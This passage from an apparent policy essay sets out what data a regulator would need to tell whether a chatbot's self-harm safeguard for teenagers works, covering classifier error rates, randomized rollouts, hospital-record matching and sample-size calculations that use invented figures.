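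Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold counts than to withhold details of how a model or safety filter works, because several companies already advertise their user numbers. Monthly figures by age group could still help a competitor, but delaying publication by six months would remove much of their commercial value and hinder researchers little. Measuring an effect seldom requires details of how the model or filter works.

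Reporting user numbers should cost companies little, because they already count their users to run their businesses. Reading conversations and following up with patients is expensive, and small firms might not be able to afford it, so regulators could reserve those duties for products with millions of users.

### A specification for one product and one harm

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot's handling of suicidal teenagers is improving, and whether a new safeguard prevents injuries. The safeguard ends dangerous conversations and connects the user to a crisis line. The regulator would need four things from the company:

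1. **Exposure.** The number of users, conversations, and conversations about self-harm each month, by age group. The company should also state how many of the ages are its own estimates.
2. **A fixed definition.** A written description of an unsafe reply, such as one that encourages self-harm or explains a method, which stays the same from one report to the next.
3. **Error rates.** How often the company's classifier misses unsafe replies and how often it flags safe ones, measured separately for each age group because teenagers use different slang.
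4. **A randomized rollout.** A period in which a random half of eligible users have the safeguard and the rest don't yet. If that is impossible, the company could introduce it region by region in a random order.

The error rates are needed to turn the number of flagged conversations into an estimate of the real number:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

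Suppose users aged 13 to 17 have 200,000 conversations about self-harm in a month, and the classifier flags 2.5% of them as containing an unsafe reply. (All figures here are invented.) If it catches 80% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the true share is (0.025 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 1.9%, or about 3,800 conversations. If it wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones instead, the true number would be only about 1,300.

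To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, clinicians would have to read about 9,500 safe conversations, which would take roughly 800 hours at five minutes each. A large company could afford this once a year, and again whenever it changed the classifier.

These figures would show whether unsafe replies were becoming rarer, but not whether fewer teenagers were being hurt. To measure that, the regulator needs data on an outcome recorded outside the chatbot, such as hospital treatment for self-harm. A national health agency could match users to hospital records and return only the number of users and cases in each half of the rollout. Some accounts couldn't be matched because they lack a real name, but this would not bias the comparison if it happened equally often in both halves.

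Suppose 4% of teenagers who discuss self-harm with the chatbot need hospital treatment within six months, and the safeguard cuts this to 3.6%. By the same calculation as for the Penda trial, each half would need about 36,000 teenagers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Including every teenage user would make the trial much less efficient. If only 0.2% of them needed treatment, the trial would need about 740,000 teenagers in each group to detect the same proportional fall. The company should therefore enrol teenagers and randomly assign them only when they first mention self-harm, provided that nobody yet knows whether the safeguard works.

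The rollout would measure the effect of the safeguard, not of the chatbot. To learn whether a companion feature helps or harms teenagers compared with not having it, the regulator would need teenagers to get access in random order from the day the feature launched. Hospital records would be useful there too, because they would show benefits as readily as harms. They would also show if a safeguard backfired, for example by ending conversations that had been keeping teenagers safe.
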